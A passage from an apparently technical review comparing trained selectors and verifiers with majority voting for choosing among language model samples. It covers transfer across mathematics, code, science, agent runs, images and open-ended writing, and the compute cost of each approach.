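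On candidates written without long reasoning, AggLM beat majority voting, but most of its lead came from prompting rather than training. A selector trained on programs, described below, beat its untrained version on most mathematics contests but still lost to majority voting.

Majority voting cannot be applied to programs and essays, so the baseline for trained selection on those tasks is a single random sample. That baseline also matters on hard multiple-choice questions, where voting can do poorly. On most of the graduate-level science questions that Bahuguna tested, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer compared with a single sample.

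### Harder mathematics

Qi and colleagues trained SSA on GSM8K and MATH and also tested it on three harder sets. The table gives scores with five candidates from Qwen2.5-7B. The untrained selector is a prompted 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the reward model is the 7-billion-parameter version that scores every step.

| Test set | Questions | Single sample | Majority vote | Untrained selector | SSA (3 billion) | Reward model | Oracle |
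|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 37.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 28.8% | 39.8% | 32.1% | 41.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

SSA beat majority voting and the untrained selector on all three sets. The untrained selector is a weak baseline, though, because it was prompted to choose by majority consensus, while SSA was prompted for the correct answer.

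SSA solved only four more AMC problems and one more AIME problem than the majority vote. Even if SSA solved every problem the vote did, five extra correct answers give p = 0.06, so these two contests alone cannot show that SSA is better.

On OlympiadBench, SSA solved 59 more problems than the vote. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the p-value would be about 0.008 even in the worst case, where SSA got wrong all 209 problems the vote got right and still finished 59 ahead. Formatting could explain the lead, because many OlympiadBench answers are formulas and a vote scored higher than SSA when another study sampled the same generator. Better answer extraction might therefore remove SSA's lead on OlympiadBench, even though the statistical evidence is stronger there than on the other test sets.

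Qi and colleagues also trained versions of SSA on GSM8K alone, which left olympiad problems much further from the training data. The 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions both scored 34.6% on OlympiadBench, above the 31.0% for majority voting. The 0.5-billion-parameter version scored 28.0%, below majority voting. Adding MATH problems to the training raised all three to between 38% and 40%. The selectors may have learned from the MATH problems to judge harder solutions, or only to write formulas in a form the grading program accepts.

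### Science and calculus exams

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI ran an early test of this kind on much larger models. They trained two verifiers, both starting from GPT-4, on competition problems from MATH. The process model learned from 800,000 human labels, each marking one step of a solution as right, wrong or neutral. It scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. The outcome model learned only whether each solution's final answer was correct, the same signal that trained SSA, AggLM and GenSelect.

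The researchers then used questions from recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for university credit, and from the AMC 10 and AMC 12 contests. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each question, and each verifier picked the one it scored highest.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
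| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The outcome model beat majority voting overall, but only because of the AMC contests, whose questions were the most like its training problems. It had been slightly better than the vote on MATH, but it did worse on all three AP exams, answering about nine fewer of the 150 questions correctly.

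The process model beat majority voting on every exam, with a total lead of about 27 questions, 17 on the AMC contests and 10 on the AP exams. The AP lead, 10 questions out of 150, is statistically significant only if the model got wrong no more than five questions that the vote got right.

The process and outcome models differed in their training data as well as their labels, so the results do not establish that step labels make a verifier transfer better. The outcome model learned from ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while the human labellers mostly saw wrong solutions that an earlier version of the process model had scored highly. Lightman and colleagues did not test an untrained selector, so the results do not show how well GPT-4 would have chosen among the solutions without training as a verifier.

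### From mathematics to programs, and back

Toshniwal and colleagues trained two 1.7-billion-parameter GenSelect selectors, one on mathematics and one on code, then tested each on both subjects. The table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench with eight candidate programs per problem.

| Candidates from | Single sample | Untrained 1.7B | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code | Untrained 8B | Oracle |
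|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.5% | 34.7% | 36.5% | 36.8% | 41.2% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | 52.0% | 53.4% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.8% | 55.6% | 56.3% | 56.5% | 58.3% | 67.0% |

The mathematics-trained selector did about as well on programs as the code-trained one, and slightly better on Qwen3-4B's programs. It also beat the untrained selector of the same size in every row, so by the test above its skill carried over. But the gains are small. The oracle scores fit a test of 454 problems, so the mathematics-trained selector's lead over the untrained one is about eight problems in the first row and three or four in the last. An untrained selector with 8 billion parameters did better than both trained ones throughout.

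Transfer in the other direction, from code to mathematics, failed. The next table shows the code-trained selector's lead, in percentage points, on the three mathematics contests. Each cell lists its lead over the majority vote, then over the untrained selector.

| Candidates from | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −6.3 / +8.3 | −8.0 / +6.3 | +1.3 / −0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | −2.5 / +2.9 | −5.6 / +3.3 | −2.1 / +5.0 |
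| Qwen3-8B | −4.6 / +0.4 | −2.1 / +1.7 | −0.8 / +2.9 |

The code-trained selector beat majority voting in only one of the nine cases, HMMT 2025 with Qwen3-1.7B's candidates, and the untrained selector did slightly better there. Training on code improved mathematics results by an average of 3.4 points over the untrained selector, while training on mathematics improved them by 10.3.

Toshniwal and colleagues say that training on code helps less because of labelling errors in unit tests and because judging programs requires attention to more things, such as edge cases, running time and implementation details. They add that earlier research found the same asymmetry between mathematics and code.

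Noisy labels could explain why the code-trained selector learned little about programs, but they do not explain as well why the mathematics-trained selector learned just as much about them. Both may have learned the same general skill of comparing numbered candidates and choosing one, and mathematics training may have added something useful only for mathematics.

Agreement between candidates is one possible explanation. In a mathematics prompt, several candidates often share a final answer, and the selector can learn that this is evidence of correctness. Programs almost never match, so a selector trained on code cannot learn this, and it would then lose to majority voting on contests where voting works well. Nobody has tested this explanation with the control from the earlier section, which merges identical answers.

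The code-trained selector also made half as many attempts per prompt during training, which may explain part of the asymmetry.

### General knowledge

General-knowledge tests differ from the training tasks in both subject and answer format. Qi and colleagues tried SSA on three multiple-choice sets without further training. ARC-C contains grade-school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer with a common misconception. The third set is MMLU-Pro, for which they report no scores by subject.

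The table gives the three sizes of SSA in order (0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters) for each kind of training.

| Test | Single sample | Majority vote | Reinforcement only | Supervised, then reinforcement | Supervised only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | 88.7% | 91.4% | 88.1 / 91.3 / 89.0 | 91.7 / 91.4 / 91.8 | 69.9 / 90.0 / 92.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.6% | 49.2% | 33.2 / 43.1 / 39.8 | 46.3 / 48.0 / 50.4 | 25.8 / 43.9 / 51.4 |
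| TruthfulQA | 62.4% | 66.2% | 66.5 / 67.1 / 64.6 | 66.1 / 64.5 / 63.9 | 49.9 / 63.9 / 66.2 |

Training selectors only by reinforcement learning worked best on mathematics, but on MMLU-Pro these selectors did worse than a single random sample. Picking a candidate at random would have scored about 43.6%, while the smallest SSA scored 33.2%. That model must have preferred wrong candidates, stated answers that none of them gave, or written answers in a form that the grading program rejected. A model that had only ever copied numbers and formulas might well mishandle option letters, but Qi and colleagues' breakdown of copied and new answers covers only the mathematics sets.

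Supervised training before reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. The 3-billion-parameter version trained this way beat the vote by 1.1 points, and the version with supervised training alone beat it by 2.2. If Qi and colleagues used all of MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000 questions, the smaller lead is about 136 questions. That lead would be statistically significant unless the selector and the vote differed on more than 4,800 questions, with one right and the other wrong. The lead is therefore probably real, but it is small. Neither smaller size beat the vote with any kind of training.

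The worked examples for supervised training contained only grade-school arithmetic, so SSA can't have learned any law or chemistry from them. They may have preserved its tendency to write out a judgment, which the selectors trained only by reinforcement learning had largely lost. Since the supervised stage slightly lowers accuracy on mathematics, a developer who tuned SSA on mathematics scores alone would have skipped that stage and chosen a version that transfers badly to MMLU-Pro.

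Multiple-choice questions should, if anything, be easier for a selector that can reason, because it can work backwards from the options. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports that Qwen3-235B scored 69.3% on mathematics and engineering questions with the options and 55.6% without them. A selector that writes almost nothing cannot work backwards in this way.

On ARC-C, majority voting already scored 91.4%, and the best SSA answered eight more of the 1,172 questions correctly. On TruthfulQA, no kind of training consistently beat voting. Voting gained 3.8 points over a single sample there, so some kind of choosing does help, although Qi and colleagues suggest that choosing among answers may not help with truthfulness. They do not give oracle scores for the three sets, which would show how much a perfect selector could improve on voting.

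These tests also lack an untrained selector, so they only partly answer the question. SSA would probably have beaten one, since the prompted 3-billion-parameter model did far worse than a random pick on GSM8K.

On harder science questions, the signals that usually help to identify a good vote stop working. In the GPQA study, vote agreement and entropy both failed, and so did the margin between the log probabilities at the answer token, which Bahuguna tested in a later version. Choosing the best number of samples for each question would have raised accuracy 14 to 17 points above a single sample, though this estimate is optimistic because it uses the answer key. A selector trained for such questions would have some room to improve accuracy, but it would have to find the signal in the reasoning itself. A search of 2026 preprints found no trained selector tested specifically on GPQA-level science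 or on law.

### Runs of software agents

An AI agent works on a task through many steps, such as running commands and reading their output. A selector for agents reads whole runs, which can last up to 200 steps and often produce no final answers to count in a majority vote.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier called Scout on 1,904 runs of coding and terminal tasks in which people had labelled every step as correct or incorrect. They first trained Scout to imitate written analyses of the runs, then used GRPO to train it to label the steps itself.

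Most steps in a run are correct, so a verifier can do fairly well by approving everything. Scout's main reward is designed to prevent this. For runs that contain a mistake, it multiplies the share of correct steps the verifier approves by the share of wrong steps the verifier catches. Approving everything therefore scores 1 × 0 = 0, whereas averaging the two shares would give 0.5.

Scout then chose among stored runs by stronger agents. The table compares its choices with those of two Google models used as untrained verifiers on the same runs. The single-run column is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

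| Test | Single run | Gemini 3.0 Flash chooses | Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | Scout chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | 81.8% | 80.9% | 84.3% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 software bugs) | 75.6% | 77.4% | 75.8% | 78.0% |

Both tests resemble Scout's training tasks. Its advantage is clear on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks are the kind that supplied most of Scout's training runs, though that advantage amounts to seven or eight tasks. On SWE-bench, the best single agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 76.8% of the bugs in one run, and Scout's choices solved only six more.

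Rahman and colleagues tested transfer on BixBench, a set of bioinformatics analyses that Scout was not trained on. Scout chose among 16 runs per task and raised the success rate from 50.1% to 53.2%. It also beat the frontier verifiers, which were not trained as selectors. They compared Scout with single runs, the oracle and other verifiers, but not with a vote. BixBench grades only the final answer, so a vote over the 16 answers was possible and might also have gained three points.

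Scout and the process model of Lightman and colleagues both learned from labelled steps, and both did better than a single attempt on a new subject. The outcome model and the reinforcement-only SSA learned from final answers, and both did worse than majority voting. These four cases differ in too many other ways to show whether step labels explain the difference in results. The mathematics-trained GenSelect also learned from final answers, yet it transferred a little to code.

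*VeriCUA* (2026) gives related evidence from agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its trained verifiers read a finished run and can also send a second model, called a probe, to inspect the computer, for example to check whether a setting has changed. On two environments absent from training, one for phones and one for websites, the 4- and 1-billion-parameter verifiers ranked first and second, ahead of GPT-5.4 with worked examples. The probes were specific to each environment, so they supplied some of the adaptation. The scores measure whether the verdict on each run was correct, and a verifier that scores higher will not always pick a better run from a set.

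Untrained selectors have had mixed results on such tasks. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), a single run succeeded 22.9% of the time. The success rate was slightly lower when GPT-5.2 chose among ten runs, and the majority-vote baseline peaked at five runs and then declined. The test covered only 14 tasks, but the results agree with Cobbe and colleagues' finding that more candidates also give a verifier more chances to score a wrong answer highly.

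*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini propose scientific laws for 118 tasks and then choose among its own proposals in groups of five. In 60% of the groups, another proposal was at least as good as the chosen one on both of the study's measures and better on one of them. This result is hard to interpret without the same figure for a random choice, which would be 80% if the five proposals ranked in the same order on both measures.

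### Questions about images

In *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, Zheng and Kurban (2026) found one way a selector can seem to work on a new task without selecting any better. They studied two open 7-billion-parameter models that answer questions about images. Their untrained selector starts from eight answers with written reasoning. It then crops, masks or slightly alters the image in six ways, asks the model for four short answers to each altered version, and favours the answer that persists across the changes. The idea is that an answer read off the image should be more stable than a guess based on the wording of the question.

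They compared this with a control that asks for the same number of short answers, but on the original image. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Test | Vote over 8 long answers | Selector with altered images | Control with the original image |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (reading text in photographs) | 54.4% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| MATH-Vision | 25.6% | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 49.5% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
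| ViLP (questions with a tempting wrong guess) | 53.2% | 52.3% | 53.7% |

On TextVQA, the selector beat majority voting by 31.8 points, but the control did so by 33.2. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from adding short answers, and none came from checking them against altered images. Short answers may match the reference answers better. The long answers were also limited to 256 tokens, which may have cut some of them off.

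The signal depended on the image, since the selector's accuracy on TextVQA fell to 7.9% when Zheng and Kurban blanked the altered images. But an answer's stability did not predict when the selector would beat the control. Selectors based on the model's confidence did no better against the control on any of the four sets, apart from differences within the noise.

They did not test a trained verifier, but their control still matters for trained selectors, because a selector that restates answers, as SSA seems to do, also changes the answers' format.

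### Open-ended writing

Essays, advice and explanations are furthest from contest mathematics, because they have no answer key and no final answers to count in a majority vote. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, tested whether choosing among samples helps on these tasks. They drew up to 64 samples per prompt from three open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini scored the chosen texts from 1 to 10.

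Of the two untrained selectors tested, one groups the samples by meaning and returns the most typical member of the largest group. The other shows the model all its samples and prompts it to pick the one most consistent with the rest.

Grouping by meaning raised accuracy on 50 mathematics problems by 10 to 29 points, depending on the model. On a larger set of 200 problems from MATH-500, it raised the main model's accuracy from 59% to 67.5%. On 120 open-ended prompts, grouping gained at most 0.30 points out of 10, and that was the best result across several sample counts. Ahmed and Elafifi put the noise at about 0.2 points. On 80 factual questions that need a longer answer, neither grouping nor asking the model to choose differed measurably from a single sample. Asking the model to choose was erratic on mathematics, where it once scored 12 points below a single sample.

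For open-ended prompts, nearly all the samples gave the same answer. For the typical prompt, 97% of the main model's samples fell into one group. All 64 of its answers to "Should I buy a horse?" began the same way and differed only in the factors they listed. The version without instruction training gave much more varied answers, with 38% of samples in the largest group, but they were far worse. Raising the temperature to 1.5 also added variety, but it lowered the quality of a single answer by 0.81 points, and choosing among the answers recovered only 0.17.

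Ahmed and Elafifi conclude that the limit comes from the samples, not the selection method. Their evidence supports this for selectors that look for consensus, as both of theirs do. Such a selector returns the most typical answer, so it would pass over an unusually good one among the samples. Two answers can also fall into the same group because they share a template, even though one gives better advice.

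A selector trained to recognise quality might still gain something on open-ended prompts. The judge scored only the texts the selectors chose. If it scored all 64 answers to each prompt, the gap between the average and best scores would estimate the most a selector could gain, as oracle accuracy does in mathematics. However, a high score from one judge is a much less reliable sign of quality than a match with an answer key.

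## Is selection worth its cost compared with drawing more samples or using a better model?

Once more samples stop improving the majority vote, extra computation is usually better used on selection, provided the selector is small or generates few tokens. If a clearly better model is available, a single answer from it often beats both selection and voting.

Most of the comparisons so far used the same number of candidates for the vote and the selector. This favours the selector, which uses extra compute to read all the candidates and write its own reasoning, while counting votes takes almost none. A fair test would use the same amount of extra compute to draw more samples for the vote.

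### What one selection costs

Zhao and colleagues report that a solution on AIME 2024 averages 10,226 tokens and an AggLM aggregation averages 3,039. AggLM is the same size as its generator, so a token takes the same compute in both models.

| Method | Calculation | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 8 | 8 × 10,226 | 81,800 |
| AggLM with 8 candidates | 8 × 10,226 + 3,039 | 84,800 |
| Vote over 16 | 16 × 10,226 | 163,600 |

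With eight candidates, AggLM generated about half as many tokens as a 16-sample majority vote. It beat that vote on AIME 2025 and both HMMT contests, but not on AIME 2024. One aggregation uses about 0.3 times as many tokens as one solution, so an eight-sample vote uses nearly as many tokens as AggLM with eight candidates.

These totals exclude the tokens AggLM reads. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, although it is faster because the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. With a prompt at AggLM's 16,384-token training limit, reading and writing together would take as much arithmetic as generating 1.9 solutions, so the fair comparison would be with a vote over about ten samples.

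SSA needs little compute because it is small and writes almost nothing. A rough estimate of compute, assuming all solutions have the same length, is the number of solutions times the model's parameters in billions. Five solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model use 35 units, and the 3-billion-parameter SSA adds 15 by reading them. In Qi and colleagues' results, this 50-unit system averaged 56.1% over five mathematics sets. A vote over 20 solutions from the same generator uses 140 units and averaged 54.7%, while a five-sample vote with the 14-billion-parameter generator uses 70 and averaged 53.0%. Part of SSA's advantage may come from tidier answer formats, as discussed earlier, so its real benefit is probably smaller.

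Training also takes compute, though only once. Building AggLM's training sets required about five million sampled solutions, 128 for each problem. If these were as long as the contest solutions, they took about 50 billion tokens. AggLM saves about 79,000 tokens per question compared with a 16-sample vote, so it would have to answer more than 600,000 questions to save as many tokens as its training sets used. The version trained on two sets per problem was almost as accurate and would reach that point after about 80,000 questions. Neither estimate includes the reinforcement learning itself.

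### More votes or some judging

In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal and colleagues ran the most direct equal-budget test, comparing a majority vote over 2N solutions with a system that writes N solutions, makes N selections among them, and takes the most frequent choice. The table gives accuracy on their 256 contest problems.

| Model | N | Vote over 2N solutions | N solutions and N selections |
|---|---|---|---|
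| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 4 | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8 | 84.4% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 16 | 84.4% | 87.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 8 | 66.8% | 69.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 16 | 68.0% | 71.9% |

With DeepSeek, taking more votes solved one more problem than selection at N = 4, but selection solved four and then seven more at the larger sizes. With QwQ, selection solved seven to ten more problems at every size.

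Majority voting with DeepSeek scored 82.8% with 8 samples, 84.4% with both 16 and 32, and 84.0% with 64. Adding samples beyond 16 did not improve voting, but the selector could still benefit from the extra candidates.

The test counts model calls, not tokens. In a selection call, the model reads up to 16 summaries and reasons about them, which may use more or fewer tokens than generating a solution. Toshniwal and colleagues also expect selection to take longer, since it can start only when the solutions are finished.

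Repeating the selection adds less accuracy than the first pass. A single tournament in groups of 16 takes five selection calls and scored 72.1%, 3.7 points above the vote's 68.4%. QwQ's 73.0% over all 256 problems, reported earlier, took 288 calls, nine for each of its 32 repetitions. The additional 283 calls gained about one more point.

Group size hardly affected accuracy. Comparing the 64 solutions in pairs, which takes 63 calls over six rounds, also scored 72.1%. Larger groups need far fewer calls, but their size is limited by how much the model can read at once.

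### When the verifier is larger than the generator

In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate computation as two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token a model reads or writes. By this estimate, checking a 1.5-billion-parameter generator's solutions with a 7-billion-parameter verifier takes more computation than sampling them, and raises the total per solution to 5.7 times that of sampling alone.

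Their verifier scores every step of a solution, and each solution's vote counts in proportion to the product of its step scores. The table compares plain voting over 25 solutions with weighted voting over five. Accuracy is the average over two mathematics sets (MATH and OlympiadBench) and one set each of science questions, commonsense questions and logic puzzles. Compute is in trillions of operations per question.

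| Generator | Plain vote over 25 | Cost | Weighted vote over 5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 56.2% | 45 | 54.5% | 52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.2% | 92 | 44.9% | 63 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.0% | 173 | 66.9% | 97 |

With the Qwen generator, majority voting over more samples was more accurate than using the verifier and took less compute. With Gemma, the largest of the three generators, five verifier-checked solutions matched the accuracy of 25 unchecked ones with a little over half the compute. With a 32-billion-parameter generator, the same verifier would add only about 22% to the compute for each solution.

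The Qwen result also depends on the subject. On MATH, the five weighted votes beat the 25 plain ones, 78.0% to 76.5%, and on OlympiadBench they were level. On the other three sets, the plain vote won by 1.9 to 4.6 points. The verifier was trained on mathematics solutions, so this is another case of trained selection losing its advantage outside its training distribution.

With 25 solutions each, weighted voting was more accurate than plain voting, 59.4% to 56.2%. But weighted voting took 253 trillion operations and plain voting took 45 trillion, so the same compute would allow a plain vote over about 140 solutions.

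Fadeeva and colleagues also tried a verifier with fewer than 20 million parameters that, like TrajSelector, takes the generator's hidden states as input. It added almost no computation, but with 25 solutions the weighted vote averaged 55.0%, compared with 55.5% for the plain vote. Weighting gained 1.5 points on OlympiadBench and lost 4.2 on commonsense questions.

Their own method uses the verifier while the generator is still writing. The generator proposes the next step of a solution, and the method accepts it with a probability that depends on two scores. One estimates whether the step is correct, and the other whether a solution continuing from it will reach the right answer. After five rejections, the method picks one of the rejected steps, favouring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions this way and takes a majority vote.

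With the 7-billion-parameter verifier, this averaged 63.1%, the best result for the Qwen generator, using 290 trillion operations. With the tiny verifier, it averaged 56.2% and generated 27% fewer tokens than the plain 25-sample vote, but that was the best of four settings, and the other three scored below the plain vote.

### Spending less on judging

Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, avoid most of the cost of judging by training a set of small decision trees instead of a language model. The trees rank the distinct answers to a question using five measurements:

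- the length of the answer
- its share of the votes relative to the leading answer
- how close its meaning is to the average of all the answers
- whether any step in its reasoning strays from the rest
- how much intermediate reasoning its paths have in common

A 23-million-parameter model turns the texts into lists of numbers for these comparisons, and the method needs no further calls to the generator.

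Marina and colleagues tested the ranker on samples from Llama 3.1 8B. The next table shows how many samples a plain vote needed to match it, calculated from their percentages. PopQA asks about facts, many obscure, and HotpotQA asks questions that require combining several facts.

| Samples given to the ranker | PopQA | HotpotQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 35 | 20 | 14 |
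| 15 | 50 | 42 | 21 |

On PopQA, the ranker with 18 samples beat a majority vote over 99 samples. Its advantage on mathematics is smaller but still useful, since majority voting needed about 40% more samples to match the ranker with 10 or 15. A ranker trained on one of the question-answering sets lost much of its accuracy on MATH-500, so a user would need labelled examples from their own task.

Stopping sampling early can also save computation. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to read two solutions, explain its judgment and rate each solution from 0 to 10. The training reward is higher when the ratings match the correct labels, and it penalises confident errors most. For a correct solution, a rating of 10 gives a reward of ln 0.9 = −0.11, a rating of 5 gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and a rating of 0 gives ln 0.1 = −2.30.

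At test time, the generator writes two solutions and the verifier rates them. If the verifier rates both wrong, the generator writes more until the verifier accepts one or the number of solutions reaches a limit. An easy question therefore usually needs two solutions and one judgment, while a vote over 16 always needs 16 solutions.

When the maximum number of solutions was low, the method was more accurate than a vote over that many solutions. When the maximum was higher, it was about as accurate as the vote and used as few as a third of the tokens. On AIME 2025, with Qwen3-32B as the generator, it scored 77% using three quarters of the vote's tokens.

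The verifier can also reject two solutions that agree on a wrong answer, which a vote would accept. But some of the saving comes from stopping early, which a vote can also do once one answer has a clear lead. Garg and colleagues compared their method with a vote of fixed size, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of judging solutions from the benefit of stopping early.

### A better generator

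The results of Zhao and colleagues can be used to compare a small model that uses a selector with a single answer from a larger model, though they did not do so.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8 candidates and AggLM | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, oracle over 8 candidates | 76.5% | 61.4% | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, one random sample | 74.2% | 69.3% | 41.6% | 46.0% |

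One sample from Qwen3-8B beat the whole small system on all four contests. On three of them, it also beat the oracle, so no method that only selects among the small system's samples could have matched it. It probably also took less computation, because the small system's 84,800 tokens on AIME 2024 required as much arithmetic as 18,000 tokens from Qwen3-8B, and a typical solution is likely to be shorter than that.

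The smaller model still makes sense on a device that cannot hold the larger one. A selector can also work on the larger model's answers, where AggLM still beat majority voting by 3.6 points on average.

Another option is to train the generator instead of a selector. Qi and colleagues compared SSA with Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that another team had trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH, which SSA also used. SSA read eight solutions of at most 1,024 tokens each, while the directly trained models could write up to 8,192 tokens. The directly trained models scored slightly higher.

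SSA has practical advantages over training the generators directly. Qi and colleagues trained one 3-billion-parameter selector and used it with all three generators, whereas direct training must be done separately for each generator and requires access to its parameters.

As reported earlier, direct training helped Qwen3-1.7B much less than AggLM did. Qwen3-1.7B had already learned to reason at length, so it probably had less to gain from more practice. Direct training is therefore more promising for a generator that has had little training of this kind.

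### A stronger model as the judge

A stronger model can judge a weaker model's answers instead of replacing it. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) drew four solutions per problem from open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. When the answers disagreed, they showed a judge one solution per distinct answer, without the vote counts. The main judge was gpt-oss-120b, which they did not train to select. Each generator also judged its own answers for comparison.

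The judge was tested with two prompts. The structured prompt makes it quote the facts that each solution relies on and check them one by one, while the free-form prompt lets it reason as it likes before choosing. Half of the test problems are altered versions of the originals. JEEBench here consists of mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
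|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 4 | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Generator judges its own answers (structured) | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b judges (structured) | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b judges (free-form) | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Oracle | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |
| Extra tokens for free-form judging | 21% | 49% | 69% |

The free-form judge closed 71% to 93% of the oracle gap, compared with a third for the trained selectors. Across the three sets, it made 264 rescues and 6 regressions. These generators are weak compared with the judge, so many of their errors are probably easy for it to spot.

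The extra tokens would have been enough for about one to three more votes. The fourth sample added 0.6, 1.4 and 0.9 points on the three sets. If later samples helped as much, the extra votes would have added less than 3 points, compared with gains of 5.6 to 12.7 from judging. Agrawal and colleagues did not run a larger vote, but it would have to add far more than that to match judging. The model gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion for each token, so its tokens take roughly as much arithmetic as the generators', though it needs much more memory.

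Agrawal and colleagues also left out a more important comparison, which is how well the judge answers the problems itself. They would have learned little from this on the altered problems, since they kept only those that gpt-oss-120b had solved. On the unaltered half, the free-form judge still beat the vote by 4.5, 9.8 and 13.2 points, but its own answers might have been even better. In Ma and Zhang's experiments, no combination of two models clearly beat the stronger one alone.

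### Choosing between them

Drawing many cheap samples makes sense when a program can match the answers and majority voting is still improving. A developer can find where accuracy levels off by plotting it against the number of samples on a few hundred questions with known answers. In the studies here, it leveled off at between about 16 samples for DeepSeek and about 64 for weaker models on MATH. After that, a few selection calls or a small ranker are likely to improve accuracy more than another batch of samples.

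On hard questions, the case for a selector depends on how the votes split. Agrawal and colleagues base their rule for when a judge should overturn the leading answer on how often answers with each number of votes are correct. On GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time (odds of 3.5 to 1), and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time (odds of 0.11 to 1). To justify overturning a 3–1 vote, the judge must therefore be about 32 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one. For a 2–1–1 split the ratio is about 10, and for a tie any ratio above 1 is enough.

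gpt-oss-120b reached a ratio of 47.5 on GSM8K, while the generators judging their own answers reached only 1.6, enough to break a tie but not to overturn any lead. A weak selector should therefore act only on ties, and a strong one can safely overrule narrow leads. Neither needs to run when all the samples agree, unless it can produce a new answer. Skipping those questions spared Agrawal and colleagues 74% of the judging calls on GSM8K but only 10% on JEEBench. The rule has a price on hard questions, since 46% of the unanimous answers on JEEBench were wrong.

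When answers can't be matched automatically, as with code, more samples help only if something can choose among them. Running tests is the first choice where they exist. Otherwise a selector is worth trying, but the gain has to justify generating all the candidates. In the programming evaluation described earlier, a trained selector choosing among eight programs from Qwen3-1.7B solved 36.8% of the problems, while a single program from Qwen3-4B solved 52.0%.

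A stronger model can either judge the weaker model's samples or answer the questions itself. Judging makes sense when the stronger model is expensive and the weaker one usually has the right answer among its samples. On GSM8K, the judge was needed on only about a quarter of the questions, and perfect selection would have scored 94.5%. On JEEBench, it was needed on 90% of them, and perfect selection would have scored 41.8%. Having the stronger model solve the JEEBench problems itself would probably work better.
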